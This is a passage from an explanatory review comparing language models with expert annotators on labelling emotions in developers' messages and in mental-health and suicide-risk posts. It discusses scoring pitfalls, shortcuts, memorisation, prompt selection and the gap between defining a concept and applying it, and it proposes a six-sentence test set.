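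Schlee and colleagues tried to supply some missing context by combining a fine-tuned text model and Gemma's answers with recent interest rates, inflation and other market data. Their best system, which averaged 27 versions, scored 0.70, against 0.66 for the fine-tuned text model alone. Most of that gain came from the averaging, since a single version typically scored 0.67. With 418 test sentences, a difference of 0.01 is too small to show that market data helped.

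On other financial tasks, small fine-tuned models still beat the newer general systems. Liu and colleagues report that a fine-tuned model labelled the sentiment of analysts' reports with 93% accuracy, against 81% for the better of GPT-6 Luna and Jev. In judging whether a statement in a company's annual report concerns the future, a fine-tuned model reached 92% and the better general system 80%. The general systems had most trouble with statements about the future that are not specific. GPT-6 Luna found 53% of these, and the fine-tuned model found 91%. What counts as "specific" is a convention that a model can learn from labelled examples, much like the broad "joy" group in GoEmotions.

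Newer models come closest to specialists when they get such examples. In *AStockArena* (2026), two researchers with finance backgrounds checked the records of AI trading agents for flaws, and two practitioners helped settle their disagreements. After seeing a few labelled cases with the reasons for each label, GPT-6 Pro and GPT-6 Astra matched the settled labels 93.8% and 91.6% of the time. The two researchers had agreed with each other on 95.8% of items before any discussion, with a kappa of 0.81. That kappa implies that they would have agreed on roughly three-quarters of the items by chance alone, so all three percentages are less impressive than they look. Comparing the models with settled labels also favours them a little, as in the empathy studies.

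*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two smaller models with specialists in assessing research papers on microbes and cancer. On multiple-choice questions, the models performed about as well as the experts, and GPT-5 and its smaller version agreed most with the experts' consensus. On questions that needed longer answers, the models agreed with each other more than the experts did, partly because the experts wrote shorter answers, which had less text that could overlap.

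## What happens when emotion must be read in a specialist setting?

In software projects and mental health services, a reader must recognise a feeling and also know the field's language and categories. Ordinary readers already disagree about emotions, and specialist codebooks add rules that outsiders do not know. A text may also leave out something a practitioner would have asked about.

### Developers' messages

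In software, "Kill the process if the test fails" is a routine instruction, and "the build broke" only states a fact. According to *SentTrack* (2026), general sentiment tools do poorly on technical text because words that sound negative elsewhere may describe neutral facts about a program.

Conversely, a message can express worry without using a word for it. *Uncovering the Causes of Emotions in Software Developer Communication Using Zero-shot LLMs* (Imran, Chatterjee and Damevski, 2023) quotes a comment from GitHub, a site where developers share and discuss code: "Isn't this a breaking change? Can we get away with it?" A breaking change stops other people's programs from working. Someone who doesn't know the term might read the comment as curiosity, but the annotators labelled it worry, which counts as a kind of fear.

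Imran and colleagues tested three models on comments from GitHub, the question site Stack Overflow and the bug tracker JIRA. The models got no examples and labeled each comment with one of six emotions (four for JIRA) or "neutral". For GitHub, the researchers later had the models choose from 27 narrower emotions, then grouped the answers under the original six.

| F1, averaged over all answers | GitHub, 6 emotions | Stack Overflow, 6 emotions | JIRA, 4 emotions | GitHub, 27 emotions |
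|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| flan-alpaca (open model) | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned on each dataset | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.59 |

On Stack Overflow, the zero-shot models had F1 scores for "love" of 0.12 (ChatGPT), 0.08 (GPT-4) and zero (flan-alpaca), against 0.86 for RoBERTa. They often answered "joy" instead. The datasets use a psychological scheme that counts liking and appreciation as love, and Imran and colleagues added gratitude. So "Thanks, that fixed it" can be labelled love, though few people would call it that. With the longer list of emotion names, GPT-4's F1 for love on GitHub was 0.70, about the same as a fine-tuned BERT's 0.71. GPT-4 could evidently recognise many of these messages once it had a more natural name for the feeling.

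The models also answered "neutral" too often. GPT-4 did so for 269 of the 400 GitHub test comments, although the annotators had found an emotion in all but about 44, so it missed the emotion in at least 225. In one of them, a developer called an on-screen keyboard "really annoying". The annotators labelled this anger, which includes annoyance in the scheme, but all three models answered "neutral". The instruction may partly explain this, because it asked which emotion the comment aroused in the model as a reader, while the labels describe the emotion the comment conveys. A reader can recognise a stranger's annoyance without feeling any emotion, so "neutral" could be a reasonable answer to the question the models were given.

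Fear remained difficult even with the longer list, where GPT-4's F1 was 0.05. Imran and colleagues attribute this mainly to GPT-4 giving answers such as "worry" and "concern", which were not on the list. But of the 140 comments that all three models got wrong, 35 expressed fear, and they counted only five unlisted answers from GPT-4 among the 140. Most of the failures must have another cause, perhaps that developers often express worry in technical terms.

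There is little newer evidence. A 2026 literature review, *Large Language Models in Software Documentation and Modeling*, describes no later test of whether zero-shot models can name developers' emotions. Newer models would probably do better, since they have nearly caught up with fine-tuned ones on social media posts. But the scheme defines "love" broadly, and any model that did not know the definition would still make mistakes.

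### The first tests on mental health text

Yang, Ji and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT and three weaker models on 11 datasets in *Towards Interpretable Mental Health Analysis with Large Language Models*. In the mental health tasks, the models had to decide whether a writer was depressed or stressed, which of several conditions a post pointed to, and what had caused the problem. Two other tasks covered emotions in conversation and their causes. The table gives weighted F1 for the mental health tasks.

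| Task | ChatGPT, zero-shot | ChatGPT, with expert-written examples | Best fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression (Depression_Reddit) | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Depression (CLPsych15) | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Stress (Dreaddit) | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Which condition (T-SID) | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| Cause of stress (SAD) | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Cause of depression or suicidal thoughts (CAMS) | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

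For the second column, the instruction also told ChatGPT to consider the emotions in the post and explain its reasoning. The experts were doctoral students in quantitative psychology, who wrote one example answer for each label. Adding their examples to that instruction raised the score by 16 points on T-SID and 7 on SAD, but by only about one on Depression_Reddit. The examples helped most where ChatGPT had to choose among several conditions or causes. On T-SID, which consists mostly of short tweets full of hashtags and slang, ChatGPT still scored only half as well as the best fine-tuned model.

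Changing a single adjective in the prompt could affect ChatGPT's score more than adding expert-written examples. ChatGPT scored 0.53 when Yang and colleagues asked whether the writer was likely to suffer from "any" stress, and 0.72 when they asked about "very severe" stress. The annotators had only answered yes or no, so ChatGPT had to guess how much stress counted as a "yes". With the expert-written examples, the scores were closer, at 0.66 and 0.75.

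Yang and colleagues also had three doctoral students rate 163 of ChatGPT's explanations for its answers. The students scored each one from 0 to 3 on several qualities, and a domain expert then checked the scores. For the 121 posts that ChatGPT classified correctly, the explanations averaged nearly 3 for fluency, over 2.7 for reliability (how far readers could trust the reasoning) and over 2.5 for completeness. For the other 42 posts, which it misclassified, the explanations were about as fluent, but more than half scored below 1 for reliability. The misclassified posts were also longer, and the explanations often left out relevant parts of them.

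Yang and colleagues describe the explanations for correct answers as close to human quality. But they chose those 121 posts because an older, much weaker model had also classified them correctly, so the posts were probably easy cases. The raters also agreed far better on fluency (kappa 0.94) than on reliability (0.53), and fluency was the only quality that did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

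In the best-known early comparison on suicide risk, *ChatGPT for Suicide Risk Assessment on Social Media* (Ghanadian, Nejadgholi and Al Osman, 2023), zero-shot ChatGPT rated the Reddit posts of 172 users on a scale from no risk to high risk. Its accuracy was 0.88, slightly above the 0.865 of a fine-tuned ALBERT, a small relative of BERT, but its F1 was 0.73, compared with ALBERT's 0.87. The study is often cited with the wrong figures. Liu and colleagues' 2024 survey reports ChatGPT's F1 of 0.73 as its accuracy, which puts it below ALBERT at 0.86.

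The 14-point gap in F1 in the original figures is weak evidence that ALBERT was better than ChatGPT, because the two models' scores seem to have been calculated differently. ChatGPT's recall is given as 1. If that were an average over the four risk levels, ChatGPT would have placed every user correctly, and its accuracy would also be 1. ALBERT's recall equals its accuracy, as happens when researchers weight each category by its size.

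### Labels from clinicians

It is also unclear how many of those labels came from experts. In *Beyond the Flag*, Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026) count 245 users in that dataset with labels from clinicians and 621 with labels from crowdworkers. For their own study, a psychiatrist labelled 516 posts from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts on a four-level severity scale. The lowest level covers posts with no sign of personal risk, such as concern for a friend. The next three are passive thoughts of death, active thoughts with signs such as a method, and an attempt or immediate danger.

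*CRADLE Bench* (Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues, 2025) covers more kinds of crisis, including self-harm, domestic violence and sexual assault. Its codebook also separates present crises from past ones. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (Sharma, Agarwal and Sirts, 2025) uses letters from people seeking a therapist's advice. Cognitive distortions are habits of biased thinking, such as deciding after one failed interview that you will never find a job.

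| Study | Who labelled | Agreement between people | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byun and colleagues | Two psychologists, a clinical resident in psychology and a social worker | Average kappa 0.63 in the last round with two labels per post | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 | Macro-F1 0.82, 0.79, 0.78 |
| Krishnan and colleagues | One psychiatrist; two others relabelled 20 posts | Weighted kappa 0.94 to 0.96 on those 20 | Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 | Macro-F1 0.56, 0.52, 0.51 |
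| Sharma and colleagues | Three psychology experts, on 101 texts where GPT-4 and the original annotators disagreed | Fleiss' kappa 0.20 | GPT-4 | Experts split about evenly between the two sets of labels |

Byun and colleagues' scores look the strongest, but their checking procedure probably favoured the models. A senior psychologist reviewed 131 of the 600 test labels, all cases in which GPT and Claude had differed from the human label. Any correction was therefore likely to bring a label closer to the models' answer, and the review could not catch mistakes that the humans and models shared. The average kappa of 0.63 understates how well the clinicians agreed, because some labels were so rare that one or two posts determined their kappa. For past self-harm, kappa was about zero even though the annotators almost always gave the same answer.

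Krishnan and colleagues' results depend heavily on one psychiatrist, who labelled the posts and wrote both the severity levels and the instruction given to the models. The researchers say that a higher score means closer agreement with that psychiatrist, which is different from being correct. Two other psychiatrists never differed from the first or from each other by more than one level, but they saw only 20 posts. Two of the three researchers worked at a company, Wondi AI, during the study.

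The largest or newest model was not always the best. In Krishnan and colleagues' test, the small Claude Haiku 4.5 did better than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, and asking Haiku to reason step by step lowered its macro-F1 from 0.56 to 0.44. The order changed on 405 short statements that clinicians had written for testing, where reasoning helped Haiku and GPT-5.5 had the highest weighted kappa of any model, 0.90. In *Between Help and Harm*, four experts and three models labelled 206 messages about possible crises. GPT-4o mini, from 2024, agreed with the experts better than the newer GPT-5 nano did, and the researchers then used GPT-4o mini to label all 2,046 messages in their collection.

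Sharma and colleagues' result is the least clear. The two original annotators agreed on only 33.7% of the texts they both labelled. GPT-4 was much more consistent, with a kappa of 0.78 between five runs on the same texts, and a small model trained on its labels scored higher than one trained on the human labels. But Sharma and colleagues tested each small model against the same kind of labels it had learned from, so the scores measure how predictable the labels are, not how accurate. The three experts could not settle which labels were more accurate, since one expert rejected both labels for 45% of the texts.

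### Where the errors come from

Byun and colleagues give examples of posts that models got wrong, including one where the models misread the writer's feelings. The writer describes at length how changes in medication left them anxious about taking any pill, and mentions having gone back to their parents because they were afraid of harming themselves. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 both labelled the post as past self-harm. The clinicians chose "no crisis" because the post is about anxiety over medicine and reports no act or intention of self-harm. The models seem to have taken the writer's fear of self-harm as evidence that it had happened.

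*Building Trustworthy Mental Health Benchmarks on Bluesky* (2026) lists similar false alarms, set off by jokes, metaphors such as calling something "depressing", awareness campaigns and posts about other people. The model in that study also missed short or indirect wishes to die, which are hard to spot by vocabulary. Clinicians learn to notice such statements, and *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) gives the example "These days I think I am a burden on society". One theory of suicide treats the feeling of being a burden as part of what leads to a wish to die, though many readers would see only sadness in the statement.

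Models can also misapply the field's rules even when they read the emotion correctly. In another post, an 18-year-old who has become homeless writes about the end of their life but is unsure whether they will act, because they do not want to hurt their girlfriend. GPT-5 labelled this as active suicidal thoughts. The clinicians labelled it passive, because under their codebook an uncertain intention without a method or plan does not count as active. The models also overused the label "child abuse" by applying it to incidents between children, although the codebook reserves it for abuse by adults. When GPT-5 reported ongoing child abuse, it was right only 54% of the time.

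Clinicians do not all separate levels of suicide risk in the same way. Krishnan and colleagues based their categories on the Columbia scale, a standard tool for rating suicide risk, as did Byun and colleagues. In Krishnan and colleagues' version, seeking help as a "last resort" indicates the third level, active thoughts. Byun and colleagues could label the same post passive if it contained no plan, preparation or clear intent. A model therefore needs each project's labelling rules as well as knowledge of general psychiatric practice.

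Models can learn some of these rules from instructions and examples. When Krishnan and colleagues gave a model up to 32 labelled posts, its weighted kappa rose from 0.70 to 0.77, but its macro-F1 hardly changed. The examples seem to have helped it rank posts by severity, but not find the smallest category, passive thoughts. In *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents*, GPT-4o mini could not clearly separate general distress from suicide-related language without examples. The researchers therefore gave it a shortened version of the human coders' manual and eight labelled entries.

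A codebook cannot supply facts that are missing from the text. Sharma and colleagues print a letter from a woman who has spent four years in an abusive marriage and says she is always told that she is good for nothing. The original annotators labelled it overgeneralisation, while GPT-4 chose emotional reasoning and all-or-nothing thinking. The passage reports what other people say to her. Whether her own thinking is distorted depends on whether she believes them, which a therapist would normally ask her before choosing a label.

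Psychiatrists sometimes decline to diagnose from written notes. For *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), two psychiatrists independently judged whether each of 1,048 clinical notes contained enough information for a diagnosis, and they agreed on 90.4% of the notes (kappa 0.59). In the resulting benchmark, requesting more information can be a correct answer. Most labelling tests leave this option out, so a model that guesses can score higher than one that flags missing information.

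In 2023, ChatGPT occasionally declined to rate a post's risk. One post used by Ghanadian and colleagues describes long-standing "ups and downs", therapy, medication and trouble sleeping. The human label was low risk. ChatGPT gave no rating when the prompt contained no examples, and answered "high risk" when it did. The researchers considered no answer better than the wrong one.

### Why one score hides what matters in a clinic

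Krishnan and colleagues assign a response to each of their levels. Passive thoughts call for a conversation, a safety plan and follow-up, while a method or access to means calls for prompt evaluation, and an attempt is an emergency. Help may come too late for someone a model rates too low, while someone it rates too high may face an unnecessary involuntary evaluation or stop confiding in anyone. Many false alarms can also exhaust reviewers, who may then overlook a real emergency.

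An F1 score does not distinguish between these harms. OpenAI's moderation service, which flags harmful content, scored an F1 of 0.86 when Krishnan and colleagues tested only whether it could separate the two higher levels from the two lower ones, but its macro-F1 over all four levels was 0.395. It placed 69 of the 123 third-level posts and 21 of the 54 second-level posts in the highest level, so more than half of the people with active thoughts would have received an emergency response.

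The 0.86 is also less impressive than it looks. The two higher levels contain 335 of the 516 posts, so a program that marked every post as high risk would score 0.79. Claude Fable 5 scored slightly lower, at 0.77, but it was much better than the moderation service at telling the four levels apart.

Where emergencies are rare, a program that never raises the alarm can also have high accuracy. *Text Psychometrics* describes a test on crisis text line conversations in which only 206 of the 2,358 cases had led the service to call emergency responders, so such a program would be right 91% of the time. For this reason, Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) used balanced accuracy in *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings*, which compared a model with four trained counsellors on chats with young people in crisis. Balanced accuracy is the average of the recall for real cases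 and the recall for all others, so a program that never raises the alarm would score 50%.

But balanced accuracy still depends on a judgment about how serious each kind of error is, because it gives the two kinds of recall equal weight. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (Lin, 2026) shows how much this judgment can matter. Lin had 11 open models rate 189 interviews and compared the ratings with the participants' own answers to a depression questionnaire, so the standard is self-report rather than an expert's label. In typical settings, two of the models ranked depressed people above others almost equally well but flagged very different numbers of people.

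| Per 100 people, of whom 30 screen positive | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 24 | 80 |
| Depressed people found | 16 | 29 |
| Depressed people missed | 14 | 1 |
| False alarms | 8 | 51 |
| Accuracy | 78% | 48% |
| F1 for depression | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Balanced accuracy | 71% | 62% |

Qwen has the better score on all three measures in the table. If missing a depressed person does *m* times as much harm as a false alarm, Qwen's total harm is 14*m* + 8 and Mistral's is *m* + 51. Mistral is therefore the better choice when a missed case is more than about 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm, even though its accuracy is below 50%. A service with few staff might still prefer Qwen, because it could not follow up the 80 people in every 100 whom Mistral flags.

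Published scores can also leave out the cases a clinic would worry about. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average recall of the three leading models, 0.91, but Byun and colleagues calculated its results on only 586 of their 600 posts because Google's content filter blocked the other 14. In a working service, the blocked messages would receive no assessment.

A clinic can partly correct a model that flags too many or too few people by adjusting its cut-off. When Lin did this with 40 labelled participants, accuracy rose from about 60% to 75%. The best method for setting the cut-off depended on the goal. Before any adjustment, two randomly chosen versions of the models disagreed on about 40% of the participants. One method cut this to 16%, but the typical model then found only 42% of the people with depression. Another method, designed to keep at least 80% of the known cases, found 78% of new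 ones and reduced disagreement to 27%.

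## Could a model give the right labels without understanding?

A model can match expert labels without reading the texts as the experts did. It may rely on a single word, or the test texts and their labels may have been in its training data. The researchers may have tried many instructions and reported the one that worked best. The model may also be able to define a category but fail to apply it outside the test.

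### Telltale words

In almost any labelled dataset, some words appear with one label far more often than chance would predict. A classifier trained on that dataset can learn to rely on these words, called shortcuts, instead of the meaning of the text. It will still score well, because the test texts come from the same source and contain the same shortcuts.

Shortcuts often come from the habits of the people who made the data. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) examines a dataset of sentence pairs for which annotators had to write a sentence that contradicted a given one. The easiest way was to deny that anyone was there, so "A boy in a large pool" became "Nobody is in a pool". As a result, every pair with the phrase "nobody is" had the label "contradiction". When annotators had to write a sentence that followed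 from the first, they often made it vaguer, turning a dog in a field into an animal outside, so "an animal" also became a clue to the label.

A clue in the data does no harm unless the classifier uses it. *UNMASK* (2026) measured how much each suspicious pattern in another set of sentence pairs affected the predictions of two trained classifiers. Of the ten patterns, six affected both classifiers and three affected only BERT. Word overlap between the two sentences had the largest effects, shifting the classifiers 11 to 15 percentage points towards predicting that the second sentence followed from the first.

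*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes an experiment closer to emotion labelling, in which Eshuijs and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to sort film reviews into positive and negative. The model did this reliably, but some actors' names were associated with positive reviews in the data and others with negative ones, and it used the names to pick a label before it had processed the whole review. Swapping in an actor with the opposite association often reversed the label.

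All these classifiers had learned from the dataset's own labels. A zero-shot model hasn't, so it can't pick up a clue that exists only in that dataset. It can still rely on general associations, such as "thanks" with gratitude. Inoshita and colleagues found a modest correlation between how plainly emotions were worded and human–model agreement, which fits that possibility. Sarcasm should reveal this reliance, because its literal wording suggests the wrong label. *Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises a 2024 test in which eleven large models detected sarcasm less well than smaller models trained for the task. But the smaller models may also have used shortcuts, so the comparison is weak evidence.

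Researchers can test directly whether a model relies on a particular word by changing only that word, in a way that leaves the right label the same, and counting how often the model's answer changes. For example, if they replace the actor's name in 100 film reviews, a model that relies on the meaning of the review should almost never change its label.

### Test items the model has seen before

Anyone can download GoEmotions with its labels, and papers about the dataset print comments next to their labels. A model trained on large parts of the web may well have read some of these labelled comments. Having read a comment alone does little harm, but a model that has also seen the label can repeat it without judging the comment.

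Researchers have several ways to look for this:

- They can give the model the first half of a test text and ask for the rest. If it reproduces a long, unpredictable passage word for word, it has almost certainly seen the text. If it fails, it may still have learned something from the text without being able to recite it.
- With models that reveal their probabilities, they can compare the probability of the original wording with that of careful paraphrases. A consistent preference for the originals suggests memory. The originals may simply read more naturally, so the researchers need to run the same comparison on texts written after the model's training ended.
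- They can look at labels that are plainly wrong. A model that gives the same strange answers as the dataset has probably seen them, since nobody would arrive at them by reading.
- They can write new texts, have people label them under the same codebook, and see whether the model's score falls.

The last check is the most useful, but the new texts must be as hard as the old ones. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, ran into this problem with coloured-grid puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from a few before-and-after examples and applies it to a new grid. Five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 63% to 89% of a well-known public set. When Beger and colleagues also made them use each rule in five other ways, such as spotting wrong examples, the models passed all five on 21% to 58% of the public puzzles and on 1% to 8% of 50 newly made ones. Some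 developers had reportedly trained on the public puzzles, but the new ones were probably harder too, and Beger and colleagues did not measure how many of them ordinary people could solve. The results therefore don't show how much of the drop came from memory and how much from difficulty. If people had taken both sets, the drop in their scores would have shown how much was due to difficulty.

People who build labelling tests sometimes assume that a model can't succeed by recalling the texts. Cook and Song (2026) write in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* that their five datasets do not rely on recall. A reader needs little outside knowledge to sort most of these texts, but one of the datasets, a collection of newsgroup messages, dates from 1995, and a model could have seen it many times.

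Memorisation is unlikely to explain most of the scores on emotion and counselling texts. On GoEmotions, the zero-shot models that Inoshita and colleagues tested often departed from the published labels even where all the annotators had agreed, whereas models that had memorised the labels would tend to match them. In a study of the wording of instructions rather than memorisation, GPT-5.4 also did well on private writing by women with a mental health diagnosis, which had probably never been on the web.

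### The best of many instructions

Anglin, Milan and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Prompt Engineering for Construct Identification with Large Language Models*, studied how much a model's agreement with trained coders depends on how the prompt is phrased. Of their three categories, gratitude came from GoEmotions and the other two came from the private writing. "Positive meaning making" is reporting that something good came out of a bad experience, and "negative core beliefs" are sweeping negative judgements about oneself, other people or the world.

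Anglin and colleagues split a codebook for each category into parts, such as the definition, the task and the rules for difficult cases, and wrote several versions of most parts. They combined these versions at random into 50 instructions per category, any of which might have appeared in a published study. They found the best and worst instructions on one third of the texts and scored them again on another third.

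| Category | Agreement between human coders (kappa) | GPT-5.4, worst instruction (F1) | GPT-5.4, best instruction (F1) | Final version, on the last third (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Positive meaning making | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Negative core beliefs | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

The final versions also included labelled examples. Wording mattered most for negative core beliefs, the category on which the human coders agreed most. The coders, a psychology graduate student and a faculty member, presumably shared knowledge that a short definition leaves out.

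Most of the 71 phrases that Anglin and colleagues examined changed how readily the model applied the label, not how well it recognised the category. Under one rule, a negative remark about "some people" is not a core belief, because the judgement has to cover people in general. Instructions with this rule had recall 0.13 lower on average and precision 0.11 higher. Only three phrases raised both, and by just 0.01. The best instruction was the one that brought the model's threshold closest to the coders'.

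Trying many instructions can undermine a claim of understanding. If researchers pick the best instruction using the same texts that produce the published score, some of its lead is luck. Anglin and colleagues avoided this by using separate texts, and the winning instructions stayed ahead, so most of the differences were real. But each search still used about 250 labelled texts, which makes it a mild form of training. An F1 of 0.83 shows that GPT-5.4 can apply the category once somebody has found the right words, while 0.55 shows that a reasonable description may not be enough.

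The form of the answer also affects accuracy. When Cook and Song had 11 open models reply with a short code, such as a letter, instead of the label's name, accuracy fell by three to six points on average.

Small differences like these can change what a study concludes. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (*Large Language Model Hacking*, 2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science, one of which had 26 emotion categories, using 18 models and at least five wordings per task. They used the models' labels to test 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They compared each conclusion with the one that human labels supported.

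Labels from GPT-4o, the best of the 18 models, showed a difference in 26% of the cases where human labels showed none. They missed 32% of the differences that human labels showed and reversed another 4%. Baumann and colleagues weight hypotheses with and without a real difference equally, so the overall rate of wrong conclusions is 31%, compared with 53% for random labels.

Even a model with an F1 of 0.93 on one task led to wrong conclusions half the time. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 posts by men and 1,000 by women, and 200 in each group are angry. A model labels every post correctly except for 40 calm posts by men, which it labels angry. Its accuracy is 98%, but an overall score like this doesn't show whether the errors all go in the same direction. The model counts 240 angry posts by men and 200 by women, a statistically significant difference (*p* ≈ 0.03), even though the two groups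 have the same number of angry posts.

A dishonest researcher could mislead far more often by picking whichever combination of model and wording gave the desired result. In 94% of the cases without a real difference, at least one combination produced a significant one, and in 68% of the cases with a real difference, at least one reversed it. The 94% is less surprising than it sounds, because there were at least 90 combinations per task. If each had an independent 5% chance of misleading, at least one would do so 99% of the time. The average of 31% matters more, because it applies to researchers who chose one combination in good faith.

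That average may still make the models look worse than they are. Many of the wrong conclusions came from results close to the usual threshold of *p* = 0.05, where a second team of human annotators would sometimes reverse the finding too. The models are also from 2025 or earlier.

Baumann and colleagues report that the type of instruction accounted for less than 1% of the variation in risk that they could explain. This seems to contradict Anglin and colleagues, but Baumann and colleagues compared only broad types, such as detailed and brief instructions, and counted the model's F1 separately, so the effect of any wording that raised F1 would be counted under F1 instead. They recommend that researchers commit to models and instructions in advance and report every combination they try. For testing a hypothesis, 100 human labels alone often protected better against false findings than 100,000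 model labels.

### Defining a category without being able to use it

Mancoridis and colleagues use the term "potemkin understanding" for cases where a model answers the questions that would convince an examiner it understands a concept, then fails in a way that no person would. The name comes from the fake villages supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. In their best-known example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. When asked to complete a poem, it paired "out" with "soft", then said that the two words don't rhyme when asked about them.

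Their experiment, with seven models and 32 concepts, measured how common such failures are. For each concept a model had defined correctly, it had to do three things:

1. It judged whether given examples were true instances of the concept.
2. It wrote a new instance under set conditions, for example a game with a certain number of players in which one player has a strictly dominant strategy, meaning a best move whatever the others do.
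3. It edited a text to make it a true or false instance, for example by filling in the missing part of a haiku.

Some of the poems came from competitions held after the models' training ended, so the models could not have relied on memory for those. The models failed about 40% of the writing and editing tasks. When judging examples, they got about 28% of the answers wrong, compared with 50% for guessing. This is reported as a score of 0.55 because the scale doubles the error rate.

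Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether the models were consistent with themselves. A model wrote an instance of a concept and then, in a separate query, judged whether what it had written fit the concept. On the same doubled scale, the inconsistency rate was 0.64 for GPT-4o, but 0.03 for o3-mini and 0.04 for DeepSeek-R1, which are both reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1 still failed 52% of the editing tasks, so a model can be consistent and still wrong.

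The LessWrong post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* argues against Mancoridis and colleagues that students often memorise definitions they can't apply, so a correct definition doesn't guarantee understanding in people either. Mancoridis and colleagues never gave the tasks to people, and their evidence on psychological biases comes from 40 posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.

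These are fair points, and the missing human comparison is the most serious. Mancoridis and colleagues answer part of the first point. They repeated the analysis using only concepts for which a model had both given the definition and judged several examples correctly, and its later answers improved only modestly.

The critic also accuses the paper of inflating its numbers by doubling them, and halves all the figures to correct for it. Halving them all goes too far, because the paper did not double the scores for writing and editing, as its printed standard errors confirm. Each model wrote about 30 examples, and an undoubled error rate of 40% on 30 answers has a standard error of 0.09, which is what the paper gives. If the paper had doubled a rate of 20%, the standard error would have been about 0.15.

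Queloz and Beckmann accept the results but dispute the name, which implies a façade with nothing behind it. GPT-4o explained the rhyme scheme and spotted its own mistake, so there is something behind the façade. In their view, a model contains many mechanisms that can work against each other, and we cannot tell from its behaviour alone whether the right one is missing, inactive or overruled. This is a good reason not to say that the model lacks the concept altogether, but the model still can't be relied on to make the poem rhyme.

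Later experiments also found gaps, but their sizes varied widely. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compared how well models recognise a character's mental state with how well they use it to answer further questions. On one benchmark, a Llama model recognised 99.4% of the states but used them correctly only 27.5% of the time, and the smallest gap for any model was 21 points. On a second benchmark the gaps were under nine points, and on a third a Qwen model scored higher on one kind of use than on recognition.

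In the grid puzzles, the models had the most trouble with the definition. Beger and colleagues asked them to write it as a working computer program, and the programs succeeded on only 6% to 25% of the new puzzles. The models did better at working backwards from a result to a possible starting grid (29% to 71%). The comparison is a little unfair, since each program had to pass many trials and the other task required only one. Still, models may find it easy to give a definition in words mainly because the web is full of definitions.

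### A test with six sentences

Researchers can guard a labelling test against all of these explanations by writing related texts in sets and looking at the pattern of answers in each set. The invented example below asks whether the writer, a software developer, expresses fear. Each later sentence changes one thing about the first. The last two columns give the answers of two simple programs. One answers "fear" whenever it finds a word such as "panic" or "terrified", and the other does the same unless "not" comes directly before the word.

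| Version | Message | Right answer | Word list | Word list that notices "not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | "I'm panicking, the new release is deleting customer records." | fear | fear | fear |
| Paraphrase | "I'm terrified, the update is wiping our clients' data." | fear | fear | fear |
| Negation | "I'm not panicking, the new release isn't deleting customer records." | no fear | fear | no fear |
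| Sarcasm | "I'm panicking, the new release has moved a button by two pixels." | no fear | fear | fear |
| Telltale word removed | "The new release is deleting customer records and my hands won't stop shaking." | fear | no fear | no fear |
| Field context changed | "The server panics when the new release deletes a customer record." | no fear | fear | fear |
| Correct | | | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

In the last sentence, "panic" is a technical term. A program panics when it stops itself after an error it can't handle, so the message is an ordinary bug report.

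An ordinary test consists mostly of sentences like the first two, which both programs label perfectly. The other four distinguish the programs from a reader. A model that answers "fear" wherever "panic" appears is matching the word. A model that fails only on the shaking hands needs an emotion word to recognise an emotion. A model that fails only on the server sentence probably reads feelings as a general reader would but doesn't know the field's vocabulary. If the base sentence came from a public dataset, success on it but failure on the paraphrase would suggest that the model had memorised it.

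If a model's label changes when the meaning of a text changes, but stays the same when only the wording changes, that is evidence that the model understands the text and gives the label for the right reason. This would not show that the model could write the developer a helpful reply.

One set is weak evidence, since tossing a coin would get all six sentences right about once in 64 tries. Researchers would need perhaps 50 sets on different subjects and should report how often a model gets a whole set right. That figure will look low even for a good model, because a model that is right on 90% of sentences, with independent mistakes, gets only about 53% of whole sets right (0.9⁶). Beger and colleagues address this by comparing the share of puzzles on which a model passed all five tasks with the share predicted from its scores on each task.

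How researchers run the test matters as much as the sentences. They should write new sentences and keep them off the web until the test is over. Several developers should label the sentences without seeing the model's answers, and any set they disagree on should count separately. The researchers should choose several wordings of the instruction in advance and publish the score for each. To check that the model can use the idea as well as recognise it, they can ask it for a new sentence in which "panic" expresses no fear, then have it label that sentence in a fresh conversation. People who know nothing about software should take the test too. If they do as well as developers on the server sentences, those sentences don't test specialist knowledge.

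### People take shortcuts too

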